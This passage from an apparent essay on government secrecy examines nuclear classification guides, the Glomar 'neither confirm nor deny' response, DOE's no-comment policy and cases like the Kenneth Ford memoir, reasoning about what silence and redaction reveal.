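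DeVolpi and colleagues conclude that the government should have ignored the article, though they admit this is hindsight. They were not neutral, having helped the defence and been suspected of leaking, but the likely alternative supports their conclusion. If the department had kept quiet, foreign readers would have had Morland's text in the spring, with its error uncorrected and nobody vouching for it. The suit delayed publication by six months, but by the end of the year readers also had the errata and the defence secretary's statement that the article's principles were broadly right. This does not establish whether any of the information helped a country to build a bomb.

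Kidder made a similar complaint to Bethe. He wrote that the government had validated the article in unclassified affidavits and had told the world that a man with only an undergraduate degree in economics had discovered the secret, which could encourage any country that did not already have it. Bethe conceded that the attention was an incentive in itself, even if the article never appeared. "But what should our government do?" he asked. He thought it would be intolerable if officials allowed the publication of every major military secret for fear of drawing attention to it. Kidder replied that they should fight to protect information that was both important and secret, but that in a case they were likely to lose, they would do better to permit publication without comment. To follow this advice, officials would have to guess in advance how a court would rule.

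The correspondence ends with an undated, handwritten note from Bethe. He still disagreed about the French, but wrote, "On exhibits 3 and 5, you are right." Exhibit 3 was the *Science* article, and exhibit 5 was Teller's encyclopedia article. Kidder believed that Bethe was conceding the whole argument. Bethe may have conceded less, because Kidder's last letter had made only narrow points about each document. Kidder had written that the *Science* article directed readers to a published paper that stated the idea openly, and that the drawings in the encyclopedia article, which Bethe had earlier called "entirely clean", showed something classified. He proved the second point by quoting a paragraph from the government's weapons classification guide, and that letter was classified Secret until 2001.

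## Classification guides that are themselves classified

Officials write many classification guides, including the weapons guide that Ray Kidder quoted to Hans Bethe, so that their staff can recognize secrets. The Department of Defense's *Instructions for Developing Security Classification Guides* (2013) describes a guide as the written record of one or more original decisions to classify. A guide has to name the secrets or come close to naming them, so it can be more sensitive than most of the documents it protects. The list of marked paragraphs that the government's classification director drew up for Howard Morland's article was a guide of this kind for one manuscript.

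### What an entry gives away

Suppose an air force has a radar with a blind spot. Its guide might contain this line:

> The fact that the northern radar cannot detect aircraft below 500 metres: Secret.

A clerk who reads the entry knows to mark any report that mentions the blind spot, but a spy can learn of the blind spot from the entry alone. The words "the fact that" present the statement as true, and the classification level shows how much harm the air force expects from disclosure. False statements rarely appear in such entries, so the entry is very strong evidence that the blind spot exists.

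Real entries use the same wording. The Department of Energy's *Historical Records Declassification Guide* (2005) is for officials who review papers more than 25 years old. In the copy that the Department of Energy (2006) released to the public, one sample entry consists of the words "The fact that...", an instruction to keep the information classified, and a code that gives the legal ground for secrecy and a period of forty years.

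The air force could write its entry more discreetly: "The lowest altitude at which the northern radar detects aircraft: Secret." A spy would then learn only that the altitude is worth hiding, perhaps because it is embarrassingly high or impressively low. But the clerk would have to mark as Secret every report that gives any minimum altitude for the radar, including wrong ones copied from a manufacturer's brochure, because the guide no longer shows which figure is sensitive.

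How much a line in a guide can give away also depends on how long the secret is. In *Removing Knowledge*, an essay on the American classification system, the historian of science Peter Galison (2004) describes how classifiers distinguish subjective secrets from objective ones. Subjective secrets, such as troop strengths and landing times, are short enough for a guide entry to contain in full. Anyone can understand them, and they soon expire. Objective secrets are scientific or technical and may take volumes to set out, so an entry can only name them.

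The two kinds of secret also differ in what an adversary could find out alone. The Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) points out that nobody can work out a military plan by research, so an adversary has to steal it or be told. Skilled investigators with enough time and money can discover a fact of nature themselves. Even the name of a secret subject helps them, because it shows which problem is worth working on.

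American rules push guide writers towards explicit entries. The Department of Defense's current manual, *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), requires entries specific enough to keep errors to a minimum. Writers may not use a range such as "Unclassified to Secret". If an item is Secret at one level of detail and Unclassified at another, they must list each case separately. They must also list related unclassified items. In the radar example, this could mean one entry for altitudes above 3,000 metres and another for those below, which would show a spy where the sensitive region begins.

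Each classified entry must also carry three short statements, headed "Value", "Damage" and "Unclassified", which explain why the item is worth protecting, what harm disclosure would do, and how staff may refer to it in unclassified settings. If the last one is "N/A", staff may not mention the matter in those settings. The department has good reason to want this much detail, since staff who don't understand an entry will guess, and mark too much or too little. But a foreign analyst who obtained the table would learn both the secret and why the United States fears losing it.

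### Finding out what matters

Before officials can hide the important parts of a technology, they have to identify them. Galison makes this point by following the Defense Department's 1999 handbook as though he were a newly appointed classifier. He must first establish the state of the art, meaning what scientists have published in any country, what Americans know but have not published, and what unfriendly countries know. He must then decide which features give the United States an advantage. One of the handbook's questions is "What are the things that really make this effort work?", which the Defense Department kept word for word in 2025.

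Epistemology is the study of how people gain knowledge, and Galison calls classification an "antiepistemology", the study of how to keep knowledge from spreading. A classifier analyses a technology much as an engineer would and then uses the analysis to stop others from repeating it.

A finished guide therefore contains research that an adversary would otherwise have to do. An adversary with a large collection of stolen papers would still have to sort the few sensitive sentences from the routine ones, and the guide's writers have already done that. Following the 2025 manual, they have also considered whether revealing a level of performance would prompt another country to start a similar effort.

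The Energy Department has condensed the analysis further into what it calls keystones, the fundamental pieces of information that need protection. When it reviewed its guides, it reaffirmed the use of keystones and revised its list of them (Department of Energy, 2022). The list presumably helps staff see why hundreds of separate entries exist, but it might well also be the most valuable single document for a spy to steal.

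Rules for releasing information can reveal as much as rules for withholding it. Galison traces decisions about one wartime method of separating uranium isotopes. In 1946 officials released some of the underlying physics. By 1952 they allowed people to publish designs and performance figures for single units, as long as nobody identified them as components of the production plant. Galison concludes that by then the main secret left was the label on the documents. A reader who saw that condition would know to look for a connection between the units and the plant.

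In 1979, the year of the *Progressive* case, the Department of Energy declassified one sentence about the principle of the hydrogen bomb, with the note "Any elaboration of this statement will be classified." The note kept the details secret but also revealed that they were valuable.

Research on new methods of separating isotopes stays open until a method shows a reasonable potential for producing practical quantities of nuclear material, and then it becomes Restricted Data. Arvin Quist, a classifier at the Oak Ridge laboratory, wrote that such a technology becomes classified only when it reaches "adolescence". This rule lets industry and universities do the early work. But because outsiders know the threshold, they can infer that a method has begun to work if its developers suddenly stop publishing. A vaguer rule would make the silence less informative, but it would also shut down research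 on many methods that never succeed.

Galison sees a dilemma. If officials classify whole fields, the secret material piles up until it obstructs industry and the government's own work. If they classify only particular facts, people who know the surrounding science can work out the missing ones. He calls the second approach "ludicrously naive". Morland's success partly supports him, since the government's own experts ended up arguing that no single concept was the secret. The department's 1997 review group had a more modest aim, however. It treated the time and resources an adversary would need as a reason to classify a scientific fact, so a deletion that delayed a competent team for some years would count as a success.

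### How far the list has to travel

A classification guide only helps people who can read it. According to Galison, just over 4,000 American officials had the authority to make original classification decisions in 2001. They made 260,678 such decisions that year, and other people applied existing decisions 32,760,209 times, or about 126 times for each new one. Everyone who applied an existing decision needed a guide or an earlier marked document to follow.

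In 2012 the government completed its first review of classification guides across the executive branch. According to Price (2012), in *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases Report on Classification Guidance Reviews*, the review covered 25 agencies and 3,103 guides, and agencies cancelled or merged 869 of the guides, or 28%. Ten years later the Department of Energy alone had 128 guides, 88 of which contained a total of 3,374 topics classified under the President's executive order. That total excludes topics classified under the Atomic Energy Act.

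In 2022, ten officials in the department could make original classification decisions, and one of them, the director of its Office of Classification, made nearly all of them. The department's 534 certified classifiers had to apply those decisions. Candidates took a test on each guide they wanted to use. The widest certification required more than 30 tests covering nearly 50 guides, so anyone who passed them all knew a large part of what the department was keeping secret.

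The department has considered merging its guides into one but says it cannot, because staff may see only the subjects they need for their work. An invented example shows the benefit of keeping them separate. Suppose each reader of a guide has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it each year, independently of the others. A single merged guide with 534 readers would have a 41% chance of leaking each year, and a leak would expose all the material. If the department instead had 128 guides of equal size with fifty readers each, each guide would have about a 5% chance of leaking. At least one would almost certainly leak every year, but on average an adversary would get about 5% of the material instead of 41%.

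Galison notes that classifiers in different compartments cannot talk to one another, so each branch develops its own habits. Two guides may then treat the same fact differently, and someone with access to both offices' documents can find the fact in those from the less strict office. To prevent this, the Department of Energy links each topic to related topics in other guides, so that a change in one leads to a change in all. These links also show which secrets are related.

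The obvious solution is to write guides that contain nothing secret. The U.S. Army's *Security Classification Guide Preparation*, an older appendix to its security regulation, recommends publishing guides in unclassified form if possible but allows classifying them if necessary. A U.S. Navy instruction has a field in each guide's record for the classification of its contents, with Unclassified as one of the options. But the Department of Defense now forbids the public release of even unclassified guides, on the ground that a collection of harmless entries may show what is critical.

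The department keeps an index of its guides and wants each title to be unclassified, with the most significant words first, so that staff can find the right guide. If a title would reveal a secret, writers may use an unclassified substitute or a number. Every five years the department also publishes an unclassified report on its review of guides, but it leaves out any guide whose existence is classified.

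### What the released versions show

John Greenewald, who runs a website of documents obtained from the government, found an entry in a military bibliography with no title or description. Intrigued, he requested the document by its report number in June 1999. A dull title might have drawn less attention than the blank did. According to Greenewald (2015), in *Weapons Classification Guide*, the document was a 63-page guide to nuclear weapons information dated 5 April 1960. The request took about eight years, and the copy he received was still heavily redacted although the guide was more than 45 years old.

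Steven Aftergood, who followed government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, requested the historical records guide in February 2006. The Department of Energy released it that June with parts removed. It said these parts were unclassified but sensitive, and would give terrorists access to the methods it used to protect information. It also said it had removed only the most sensitive material.

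The released security chapter still includes the heading for communications security, with the topics under it removed, and the heading for countermeasures against hidden listening devices. Under the released rules on vulnerabilities, information from documents written before 1980 is unclassified, while later information stays secret until the weakness no longer exists. This doesn't reveal any particular weakness, but it shows that the department thinks some of those recorded since 1980 may still exist.

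In one of the released passages, the department lists information about earlier leaks of nuclear secrets among the categories that must stay secret for more than 25 years, because such information "typically points to where the information can be found". The leaked material may be in a library, and the department classifies its own record of the leak so that nobody can use the record to find the material.

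Some cuts only moved the boundary of secrecy to a place where outsiders could see it. An item from Aftergood's newsletter, reprinted by the History News Network, points to the guide's appendix on nuclear weapons accidents. The appendix gives a short history of the accidents and requires a classification review for any further information. This gives staff a clear rule, but it also shows outsiders roughly how much the government was willing to admit.

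For the 1997 review, the Department of Energy asked a group to decide which information it no longer needed to protect, then published the group's report without the classified parts. According to the contents page, one of the missing appendices was the summary of topics the group proposed to declassify, which was classified as Secret Restricted Data. This made sense because every topic on the list was still secret until an official approved its release, but it meant that the public could not see which topics the group had proposed.

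A different kind of list avoids stating secrets. The Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List* (2005) is a public booklet for staff of other agencies who might come across nuclear information in old files. It lists broad subjects, about fourteen pages of words and phrases, and the names of sites, organizations and people connected with the nuclear programme. A reviewer who finds these terms in context sends the document to an expert. The booklet warns, "This book will not help you determine what is and what isn't classified."

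The booklet can be public because most documents that contain one of its words are probably harmless. Suppose reviewers' key words flag 90% of the sensitive documents in an archive and 45% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 2, as with the clumsy censor described earlier. If one document in a hundred is sensitive, a flagged document has only about a 2% chance of being sensitive. Experts then have to read about 45 harmless documents for every sensitive one in the archive. A precise list would spare them this work, but it would have to stay secret. Governments face the same choice with the hazard indicators they supply to AI companies.

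### A wartime list with decoys

During the Second World War, the American government had to send a list of sensitive subjects to people without clearances. On 28 June 1943, the Office of Censorship, which ran a voluntary system for the press, confidentially asked editors and broadcasters to publish nothing about war experiments involving atom smashing, atomic energy or atomic fission. The request also listed materials and equipment to avoid mentioning, along with nine elements and their compounds: polonium, uranium, ytterbium, hafnium, protactinium, radium, rhenium, thorium and deuterium.

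The usual account is that some of the elements were decoys, included to hide which ones mattered. The list fits that account, since six of the nine are radioactive or, like deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen), had an obvious place in nuclear research, but ytterbium, hafnium and rhenium had no obvious place in it.

The decoys could not have hidden much. Chemists then knew about ninety elements, so an element picked at random had roughly a 7% chance of being one of the six relevant ones. An editor who knew that the list contained three decoys, but not which they were, would give each listed element a 67% chance, compared with 100% if there had been no decoys. The list included all six relevant elements but only three of about 84 irrelevant ones, so a relevant element was about 28 times as likely to be listed as an irrelevant one. To reduce this likelihood ratio to 1, the office would have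 had to list every known element.

A physicist could have picked out the decoys more easily than the editor, because a physicist knows which elements are radioactive. The request also revealed the general subject by naming atomic energy and fission. The decoys may have kept a journalist from fixing on uranium, but they did not hide a secret atomic project from anyone who understood those terms. The office had little choice but to name the subject, since editors could not otherwise have known to keep quiet about it.

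### The Bullrun guide

In September 2013 the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and ProPublica reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) could defeat much of the encryption in everyday use on the internet. They relied on documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the agency, including the classification guide for Bullrun, the code name of the decryption programme.

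The guide was meant to stop staff from revealing what the agency could do. To tell them what to protect, its writers had to state that the agency had capabilities against the encryption in several common technologies, which they named. The entries described no methods, so an engineer could not have used them to break any encryption, but each stated a confirmed fact and was labeled Top Secret.

Cryptographers had long suspected something similar, and the guide was unusually good evidence because an agency has little reason to exaggerate its abilities in instructions to its own clerks, as it might in a budget request or in a public speech meant to frighten an enemy. But the entries did not specify whether a capability against a technology applied to one badly built product, every product of that type, or something in between.

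Intelligence officials had asked the newspapers not to publish, arguing that foreign targets might switch to other forms of encryption. If any did, the guide helped cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Its contribution is hard to measure because the newspapers also released briefing papers and budget documents containing similar evidence at the same time.

### Rules that people cannot read

The American guides bind officials and contractors who are cleared to read them. Other governments have applied secret lists to everybody. Glavlit, the Soviet censorship office founded in 1922, kept an index of information banned from the open press. Censors nicknamed it the Talmud. The index was secret and writers had no right to consult it, so they learned what was in it from the changes that editors and censors demanded.

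A Soviet author who could compare an original text with the printed version had some evidence about one entry in the index. But authors who do not know exactly what is forbidden tend to avoid harmless subjects too. The Soviet system therefore resembled the censor in the earlier table who stops 90% of everything, and a foreign reader could learn little from any single omission.

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets is public and sets out broad categories of secrets, including major decisions on state affairs and matters of economic and social development. The secrecy authority and central departments then issue detailed lists of what counts as secret in each field. Many of these lists are themselves classified, as the campaign group Human Rights in China documented in *State Secrets* (2007), and the 2010 version of the law requires officials to publish them only within the relevant circles.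 A journalist can read that economic matters may be secret but often cannot find out which ones are.

The objection to such a system is that people can only guess at how to obey a rule they cannot read, and they cannot show that it is foolish or unlawful. The Energy Department replied in its letter to Aftergood that a classification guide only instructs staff and does not regulate the public. A police force may likewise keep its patrol schedule secret even though the criminal law is public. The department's answer is fair for classification under the executive order, because an outsider who has never held a clearance has no duty to consult the guide.

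It works much less well for nuclear information. Because Restricted Data is "born secret", the category can cover an outsider's own ideas. Only the guides show in full what officials have released from it and what they still withhold. Morland could not have looked up whether his ideas were still secret, and the department could not have told him without confirming something. Here the American arrangement is closer to the Chinese one than the letter suggests, although it covers a far narrower subject and a court must approve any order to stop publication.

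Users of the guides can challenge them, and the Department of Energy reports that most of its decisions to declassify begin with such a challenge. This is a check on secrecy, but the users' careers depend on their clearances, and they may not know what a historian or a neighbour of a weapons plant would want released. In the department's 2022 review, reviewers recommended a longer period of secrecy for 12 topics and a shorter one for none.

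Outsiders can contest a decision to some extent without seeing the rule behind it. Aftergood had 30 days to appeal against the cuts and could then have gone to court, where a judge might have inspected the missing pages. Members of the public who answered the 1997 group's request for comments asked for a more useful remedy, unclassified summaries of whatever the department withheld. Many of them accepted that weapon designs should stay secret. They wanted "high fences" around a small number of sensitive subjects and the release of most of the rest, so that outsiders would at least know roughly which subjects were secret.

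## Why officials neither confirm nor deny

An official who knows exactly what a classification guide covers can still reveal secrets through the pattern of her answers. Suppose reporters ask an agency about 100 rumours in a year, and ten of them are true and secret. The official denies the 90 false ones and declines to comment on the rest. She has not lied or disclosed any document, but any reporter who compares her answers can tell which ten rumours are true.

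Silence becomes less revealing only gradually as the official denies fewer of the false rumours. If she denies 81 of the 90 and declines to comment on the other nine, a rumour that meets with silence has a 53% chance of being true. If she denies 45, the chance is 18%. It stays at the original 10% only if she denies none. "We can neither confirm nor deny" therefore hides the truth only if officials say it whether or not the rumour is true. They have to say it even when a rumour is false and damaging and a one-word denial would end the matter.

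An agency could also hide the truth by denying everything. That response is just as uniform, but it requires officials to lie, sometimes to a court, and once a lie was exposed, people would doubt their honest denials too.

Officials have long had trouble following the rule. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his blog that the Atomic Energy Commission decided early on not to comment when outsiders speculated about weapons, because its staff understood that telling outsiders they had hit on a secret would reveal it. But staff sometimes approached editors privately. *H-bomb headaches* (Wellerstein, 2015) notes that they might say "no comment" about one paragraph of an article but not another, so the editor knew which paragraph to look at.

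### The Glomar Explorer

The refusal to confirm or deny is usually called the "Glomar response", after a ship. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had the *Hughes Glomar Explorer* built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from about 17,000 feet down in the Pacific. The industrialist Howard Hughes supplied the cover story that the ship would mine the ocean floor for manganese. Then armed burglars broke into a Hughes safe containing a document about the project, and a garbled account reached the *Los Angeles Times*. The federal appeals court in Washington told the story in *Phillippi v. C.I.A.* (1981).

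William Colby, the CIA's director, tried to contain the leak. He was encouraged by an episode in the Second World War, when a Chicago newspaper revealed that the United States had broken a Japanese naval code and Japan did nothing about it. Colby and his colleagues briefed editors on the project in exchange for a promise not to publish until someone else did. The *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, *Time*, *Newsweek* and the three big television networks were among those who agreed. To keep the story from the public, Colby had to confirm it to the people best placed to spread it. The columnist Jack Anderson broke the story on 18 March 1975, which released the others from their promise, and reports appeared everywhere at once.

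The next day President Gerald Ford met Colby and the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, to discuss how to respond, according to Unredacted (2012), a blog about declassified records. Schlesinger was energy secretary four years later, during the *Progressive* case.

Colby's efforts had left some journalists suspicious. *Time* reported that a few thought the CIA had secretly wanted the story out, and that others thought the submarine might be a cover for some other mission. Harriet Phillippi, the Washington correspondent of *Rolling Stone*, tried to find out by requesting all records of the CIA's attempts to persuade the press not to publish. She filed her request under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records.

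The CIA replied that whether such records existed was itself classified. Even a fully blacked-out list of telephone calls about the ship would have shown that the CIA had a reason to make them. In the D.C. Circuit's *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), Judge J. Skelly Wright treated the answer as a document, as if Phillippi had asked to see a page that read either "Yes, we have records" or "No, we do not" and the agency had refused to show it to her.

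Phillippi argued only that the government should have to defend such an answer in public, not that it could never give one. The court agreed. Judges could read sealed affidavits, since there were no other documents to inspect, but the CIA first had to explain its silence publicly in as much detail as possible and let Phillippi challenge the explanation. Judge George MacKinnon dissented, objecting that this would force the agency to disclose secrets to protect them.

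MacKinnon's worry had some basis. A public explanation is safe only if the agency could have given the same one about a ship it had never heard of. By the time of the appeal, the government was relying on an affidavit from the national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, who swore that acknowledging the involvement of particular agencies "would disclose the nature and purpose of the Program". He could not have sworn to that if there had been no program. The statement was less risky by then, because government papers in a Los Angeles tax case had already revealed that the United States owned the ship.

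The first Glomar response probably concealed little from Americans who followed the news. Nobody had yet seen the CIA give the same answer about a ship it had nothing to do with, so readers had no reason to think it would. The answer protects secrets better as an agency builds a record of also giving it when there is nothing to hide. But outsiders can seldom check that record, because the agency does not tell them afterwards which refusals hid nothing.

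In May 1977 the new Carter administration admitted that the CIA had run the project and had tried to hold back the story. It acknowledged 154 documents of the kind Phillippi wanted, released 16 in full and 134 with deletions, and withheld four. In 1981 the D.C. Circuit let the CIA keep the rest secret because releasing it might reveal the ship's purpose and whether the mission had succeeded.

### The Energy Department's rule

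The Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014), a bulletin staff call GEN-16, gives the most detailed public instructions for keeping silent. It is for employees with clearances who come across classified information in a book, in a newspaper or online. It defines a comment as any activity that would let an uncleared person locate the information or confirm that it is classified or technically accurate. Outsiders can learn nearly the same things when officials suppress information.

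The bulletin has separate rules for classification status and technical accuracy because an employee can reveal one without revealing the other. An employee who mentions that a magazine article is under review has commented on its status, but the article might still be wrong. Saying that the article's drawing is right is a comment on accuracy, though the department might have declassified what it shows years ago. An outsider who hears both remarks knows that the drawing is right and that the department wants to hide it. When the managing editor of *The Progressive* asked the department to verify Morland's facts, officials first answered with a statement about status rather than accuracy.

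Much of the bulletin covers actions that reveal information without anyone speaking. Employees may read and share unmarked publications that contain classified information, and may collect publications on a broad subject such as uranium centrifuges. But they may not limit a collection to publications that contain secrets, because anyone who saw it could tell which publications those were. They may cite a well-known book if most of it is harmless and the reference does not point to the classified part. If they write in the margin that a passage is accurate, their copy needs a classification review and may become a classified document, even though the same edition is on sale in shops.

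The bulletin's covering memorandum extends this reasoning to computers. When a classified document gets onto an ordinary computer, security staff normally have to clean the machine. The memorandum makes an exception for employees who only read such a document online and did not save it, forward it or print it on a printer that keeps a copy. One reason is that cleaning "may be counterproductive by drawing attention to the document". If technicians removed someone's computer an hour after they opened a particular web page, their colleagues could guess that the page contained classified material.

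The bulletin also warns employees that using "no comment" selectively may itself confirm classified information. It suggests a reply that covers a whole subject, such as answering any question about weapon yields or stockpile locations with "We do not comment on this type of information." Sylvia Chavez, who trained staff at Sandia National Laboratories, a weapons laboratory, used this point in a quiz. In Chavez (2020), *DOE Gen-16 Rev 2 "No Comment" Policy*, a member of the public asks a speaker roughly how much uranium is in a nuclear weapon. The speaker declines to comment, admitting to being unsure what is allowed, and staff have to decide whether this follows the policy. By the bulletin's reasoning it does not, because the speaker answered other questions but hesitated over this one.

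*Classified and Public*, from the Federation of American Scientists' secrecy newsletter, describes another training package, in which an acquaintance called Joe asks whether an employee can believe there were weapons in a certain country, a fact that is classified. The employee must not reply, "I thought everyone knew that." The package suggests saying "I never really thought about it", or that the department does not confirm or deny the presence of weapons "in most countries". Neither is ideal, because the first will often be untrue and the second invites Joe to ask which countries are the exceptions.

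Joe also asks whether the department is holding up a book about nuclear weapons. The wrong answer is that the review is slow because the book contains a lot of classified information and is also boring. A third example of what not to say is that you hope terrorists will read a certain article because the weapon design in it "was a joke". This seemingly harmless remark is a problem because an employee who mocks bad designs would have to stay silent about a good one, and that silence would suggest the design is sound. The current regulation, *Management of Restricted Data* in the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids cleared people only to "confirm or expand upon" such information. The training must therefore also tell them not to debunk it.

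The bulletin does not fully remove the problem. Speakers at public events may still answer a question in a classified subject area if they know the specific answer is unclassified, and the more of these questions they answer, the more their refusals stand out. Refusing to discuss any yields avoids this only if nobody in the department ever discusses one, and the government has declassified some yields.

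### What official word adds

Officials often refuse to confirm things that newspapers have already printed. The legal defence of this practice draws heavily on the Fourth Circuit's decision in *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby* (1975), issued a few weeks before the Glomar story broke. Victor Marchetti, who had worked at the CIA, and John Marks, who had worked at the State Department, had written a book, and both had signed agreements not to reveal classified information. The CIA first asked for 339 deletions and reduced them to 168 after negotiations, so an item's presence on the first list was weak evidence that it was sensitive.

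Marks and his co-author argued that some of the material was already public. Judge Clement Haynsworth replied that it was one thing for a reporter to speculate that something was so, and "quite another thing" for someone with official knowledge to say it. Readers discount reports from uncertain sources, but they would not discount an insider's statement. Haynsworth also worried that a leaker could make a secret publishable by leaking it first. Marks had declined five times to say whether he was the unnamed source for magazine articles that he and his co-author offered as proof that the material was public.

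Courts later developed a test for when the government has given up its right to neither confirm nor deny. In *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990), the D.C. Circuit held that a requester must point to an earlier disclosure that was official and documented, matched the information requested, and was at least as specific. News reports do not count, however many there are. A partial admission does not require the government to disclose the rest, so papers showing that it owned the *Glomar Explorer* would not oblige the CIA to say what the ship was for.

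The Supreme Court considered the claim in a much graver case, *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022). Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantanamo Bay, said the CIA had held him at a secret site in Poland from December 2002 to September 2003. He wanted two former CIA contractors who had helped devise the agency's interrogation program to testify for Polish prosecutors investigating Polish officials, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Abu Zubaydah and the State Secrets Doctrine*. The European Court of Human Rights had already found the site was in Poland. The US government still refused to confirm it, and a divided Supreme Court upheld the refusal.

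Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that the contractors' confirmation or denial "would be tantamount to a disclosure from the CIA itself". Because the testimony was for Polish prosecutors, almost any useful answer would have implied that there was something in Poland to investigate, even if the contractors never named the country. Justice Elena Kagan agreed that the location was privileged but would have let a judge try to separate it from testimony about how the CIA had treated the prisoner.

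Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissented. He saw no evidence that making the government "acknowledge what the world already knows to be true" would create further danger (Truthout, *Supreme Court Says Torture at CIA Black Site Is a State Secret*).

Gorsuch's reply is strong as a point about information, since someone who is already 95% sure that the site was in Poland learns very little from an official yes. But Breyer relied mainly on the CIA's claim that foreign intelligence services cooperate because they trust it to keep quiet, and that an admission would break that trust even if it surprised nobody. Foreign governments can also ignore a newspaper report more easily than an American admission, which their own voters and courts will expect them to answer. The Soviet Union was in a similar position after the Glomar story.

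Breyer's argument is harder to test than Haynsworth's because it depends on what foreign officials privately expect, and the CIA is almost the only witness to that. Haynsworth's depends on how far readers believe insiders, which anyone can judge. Because Breyer argues for keeping a promise, his reasoning would also apply equally to a promise that the agency should never have made.

### Kenneth Ford's memoir

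In 2014 the Department of Energy reviewed *Building the H Bomb*, a memoir by Kenneth Ford, who was 88 and had worked on the first hydrogen bomb as a graduate student. A department historian had suggested that he submit it. In August an official wrote to Ford that the team was "quite taken with your manuscript" but had some concerns. In November the department sent him a list of 60 passages to remove, about a tenth of the book.

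Ford refused, and in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Kenneth Ford* (2015), he says he answered all 60 items. Some concerned events before or after he held a clearance, and other cleared scientists had already published some of the rest. The department wanted him to delete the dimensions of the first test device, although the Los Alamos laboratory had given him an unclassified photograph of it next to a person and a jeep.

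The list was a very precise comment on classification status. It did not break the department's rules, because GEN-16 lets officials give the result of a review to the person who submitted the document. But Ford was free to describe the correspondence, and he showed it to William Broad of the *New York Times*, whose report also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hydrogen bomb physicist's book runs afoul of energy department*. One email to Ford went beyond classification status. In it, a classification officer warned that the book's discussion of "design nuances" would "encourage emerging proliferant programs", meaning countries trying to build such weapons. Like the department's 1979 warning to *The Progressive*, this suggested that the information was accurate, because the danger would be slight if it were wrong.

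Still, the cuts were poor evidence that any particular passage mattered. Wellerstein, who helped Ford trace his sources, explains that reviewers have to follow their guide, which permits only a few bare statements about how hydrogen weapons work. They would therefore object to almost any fuller account, however old or familiar. If reviewers marked 95% of the sensitive passages on weapon design and 80% of the harmless ones, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.2, and a reader would learn almost nothing from a mark.

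Wellerstein thinks the department was reacting less to the content than to who was saying it. He compares the case with Hans Bethe's 1950 article in *Scientific American*. The Atomic Energy Commission made Bethe cut a basic statement that Louis Ridenour, a physicist with no access to secrets, had published in the same magazine a month earlier. Ridenour was giving an opinion, but an adversary could have inferred from the same statement by Bethe that the weapons laboratory had looked for an easier way and not found one.

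As a concession, Ford offered to change "in fact" to "reportedly" in two places where he gave the explosive yield of a test. Readers would still get the number, but without a former weapons physicist vouching for it. The same change might have served the purpose of many of the other cuts, although the department had told him to remove those passages. Richard Garwin, one of the main designers of the hydrogen bomb, had called the memoir "accurate as well as entertaining" in a comment printed at the front of the book, which was a plainer statement about its accuracy than anything the department is known to have written.

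The department declined to comment when the book came out in March 2015 and did not go to court. The attention from Broad's report made the book a bestseller in several of Amazon's categories, but no cabinet secretary swore that Ford was right, and no list of marked paragraphs entered a court file. In the Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections*, Steven Aftergood contrasts this restraint with the *Progressive* case and notes that the department still had legal authority it had not used.

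Ford wondered what would have happened if he had never submitted the manuscript. Probably the book would have sold modestly and the department would have said nothing. Once he had submitted it, any answer would reveal something. By approving the whole text, the department would have told him that information its guide called secret was fit to print, and by listing cuts, it told him which passages were in dispute. Its duty to review insiders' books therefore conflicts with its duty not to comment. The department can reduce the conflict only by keeping its guide up to date, so that the list of cuts is short and the author has less reason to complain about it.

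### What uniform silence costs

When an agency will not say whether records exist, a judge may have to rule on affidavits that only one side has read. The D.C. Circuit acknowledged this weakness in 1976, but its remedy, a fuller public record, takes time. The Military Audit Project sued to obtain the *Glomar Explorer*'s contracts, and by 1981 the case was before the D.C. Circuit for the third time. By then, three district judges had worked on the case and three CIA directors had left office since it began.

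Neither confirming nor denying information deprives historians of facts. The yield of the B-53 bomb, nine megatons, had been in print for decades when the government declassified it in November 2014. Until then, reviewers had to black out the number in old papers. This had some logic, because leaving in the yields that the press had got right would have made every published figure that reviewers struck out look wrong. But protecting a familiar number for a bomb already out of service took time that reviewers could have spent releasing other files. It also kept people who knew the yield from correcting historians who had it wrong.

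The main harm to the public is that officials cannot correct false stories. GEN-16 allows exceptions for safety, the environment and public health, so officials can, for example, reassure people who live near a weapons plant. Each exception weakens the rule a little, because if the department regularly denied alarming stories that were false, residents would worry about the ones it did not deny. An agency may still decide to speak despite what that reveals, as the National Security Agency apparently did in December 2026, when it urged the most sensitive US networks to hurry their switch to newer encryption standards.

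Uniform silence protects wrongdoing as effectively as it protects secrets, without anyone having to lie. An agency that has run a secret prison can avoid defending itself by giving the same answer as one that has not, which leaves the innocent agency unable to clear itself. Judges can ask for sealed evidence, but the Supreme Court ended Abu Zubaydah's suit, and the Polish prosecutors did not get the testimony.

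## Gaps, cuts and differences between versions

A policy of silence has to start on some date. Outsiders who know what people were saying before then can notice the change and may learn something from it, even if nobody breaks the silence.

### The missing fission papers

In 1939 physicists announced that uranium atoms could split and release energy, which they called fission, and more papers quickly followed. Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist recently arrived in the United States, urged scientists in the Allied countries to stop publishing data. Many did so voluntarily. According to NIST's *World War II Research*, a chapter in the official history of the US standards laboratory, American journals did not come under effective control until almost a year later, after Germany had invaded Denmark and Norway.

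Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. By 1942 he was a senior lieutenant in the Red Army. He noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from some recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a nuclear weapon, and he wrote to Stalin recommending that Soviet research resume. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short notice on the anniversary of his birth, says the army recalled him from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

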